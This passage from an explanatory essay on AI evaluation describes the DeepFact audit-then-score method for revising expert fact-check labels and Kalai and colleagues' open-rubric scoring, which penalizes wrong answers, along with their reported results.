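The opposite approach is to accept that the reference will contain mistakes and keep correcting it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a project by researchers at Duke, Amazon and Boston University, applies this to the long research reports that AI agents write after searching the web. The researchers object to checking a report only against its own citations, because a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and many claims have no citation. Their reference is the wider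 scientific literature, as interpreted by an expert.

To test how reliable the experts were, the researchers recruited PhD students with publications in fields such as public health and control theory. The students judged claims from reports on questions they had written themselves. Among these claims, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained a planted error. The students classified only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, while rejecting every one would have scored 84%. Even if they wrongly rejected all 23 claims without a planted error, they must have accepted at least 33 of the claims with one.

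The procedure that Huang and colleagues propose, *Audit-then-Score*, treats such labels as a first draft:

1. An AI system checks the same claims.
2. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits a different one with its evidence and reasoning.
3. An expert compares the two cases and decides whether to change the label.
4. The AI system receives a score against the revised labels.

The same students carried out three rounds of audits, without knowing how good each AI system was.

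| | AI system that challenged the labels | Hidden claims labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before any audit | None | 60.8% |
| Round 1 | A general research agent using GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| Round 2 | DeepFact-Eval, the project's own checker, using GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| Round 3 | DeepFact-Eval using GPT-5 | 90.9% |

Based on the published percentages, the students corrected 32 mistakes in the first round after seeing the agent's case. On another 23 claims, they had been right and the agent was wrong. They kept their own answer on 19 of these, so they weren't simply copying the AI. They ended up more accurate than they had been alone and more accurate than the agent, which was right on about 73% of claims. However, the student and the agent were both wrong about another 16 claims, and all of these stayed wrong. An audit that starts from disagreements can't find errors that both sides share.

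DeepFact-Eval also has an advantage on the finished benchmark because its arguments influenced the labels wherever the students found them convincing. It scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1, while the best rival scored 69.1%. Huang and colleagues recognize that repeated updates could tune the benchmark to the participating systems. They plan to rely mainly on AI auditors and have experts review the labels again once more than 5% have changed.

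The benchmark covers 944 claims from 20 reports and took over 400 hours of expert work. About two-thirds of the experts' time on the test claims went into the first labels, so the audits took less time than the initial labeling. Revisable labels make a reference more accurate, but building one still takes a lot of expert time.

The claim "the hotel is charming" would never reach an auditor, because Huang and colleagues class opinions and moral judgments as non-verifiable and told the students to avoid opinion-based questions such as "is X good?" If an evaluator audited the claim anyway, one side could submit glowing reviews and the other complaints, and the label might change with every round. The evaluator couldn't tell whether the changes were improvements, because nobody can plant a claim about charm with a known answer.

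### Stating what a wrong answer costs

Kalai and colleagues call the value of an answer "context specific and subjective". An invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, but a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could be dangerous. Most popular benchmarks don't measure such differences. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model's expected score is always at least as high if it guesses as if it admits it doesn't know.

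Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, which gives the model the scoring rule along with the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and declining scores 0. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 therefore makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Exams have long penalized wrong answers, but a model can adjust to the penalty only if it is given the penalty.

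They tested this on 4,326 factual questions with a simple method for reducing errors, a small version of the consistency test behind semantic entropy. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they weren't. Under ordinary scoring, which has no penalty for errors, the method looked harmful. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61% because some of the answers it withheld were right.

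With a penalty of 1, the consistency check helped every model. The table gives the average score per question.

| | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule not stated, with consistency check | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

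The penalty alone makes the consistency check worthwhile, whether or not the model is told the rule. Stating the rule has a separate benefit, which was large for Grok 4 and small for Gemini 3 Pro, but it did not make the models cautious enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 and no consistency check, all four models had negative average scores, so they would have done better by declining every question.

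Kalai and colleagues also report that the check improved scores when the stated penalty was zero. But in that condition they changed the method so that the model chose the better of its two answers and never declined. So the result doesn't show that a model can decline to answer without lowering its score when only accuracy counts.

The paper acknowledges that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that follows stated rules well may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question. Its scoring method does not account for hedged replies such as "I would guess 1998", and it still relies on stored answers to decide which replies are right. The mathematical analysis likewise begins by dividing all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and does not say how to classify a disputed case.

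For a travel assistant, a stated rule could award one point if the assistant calls a hotel charming and the guest agrees, subtract three if the guest disagrees, and give zero if the assistant offers no opinion. The assistant should then call the hotel charming only if it thinks the guest is more than 75% likely to agree. This instruction is clear, and it might lead the assistant to ask what the guest likes. But the evaluator can't calculate the score until the guest has stayed at the hotel and been asked about it.
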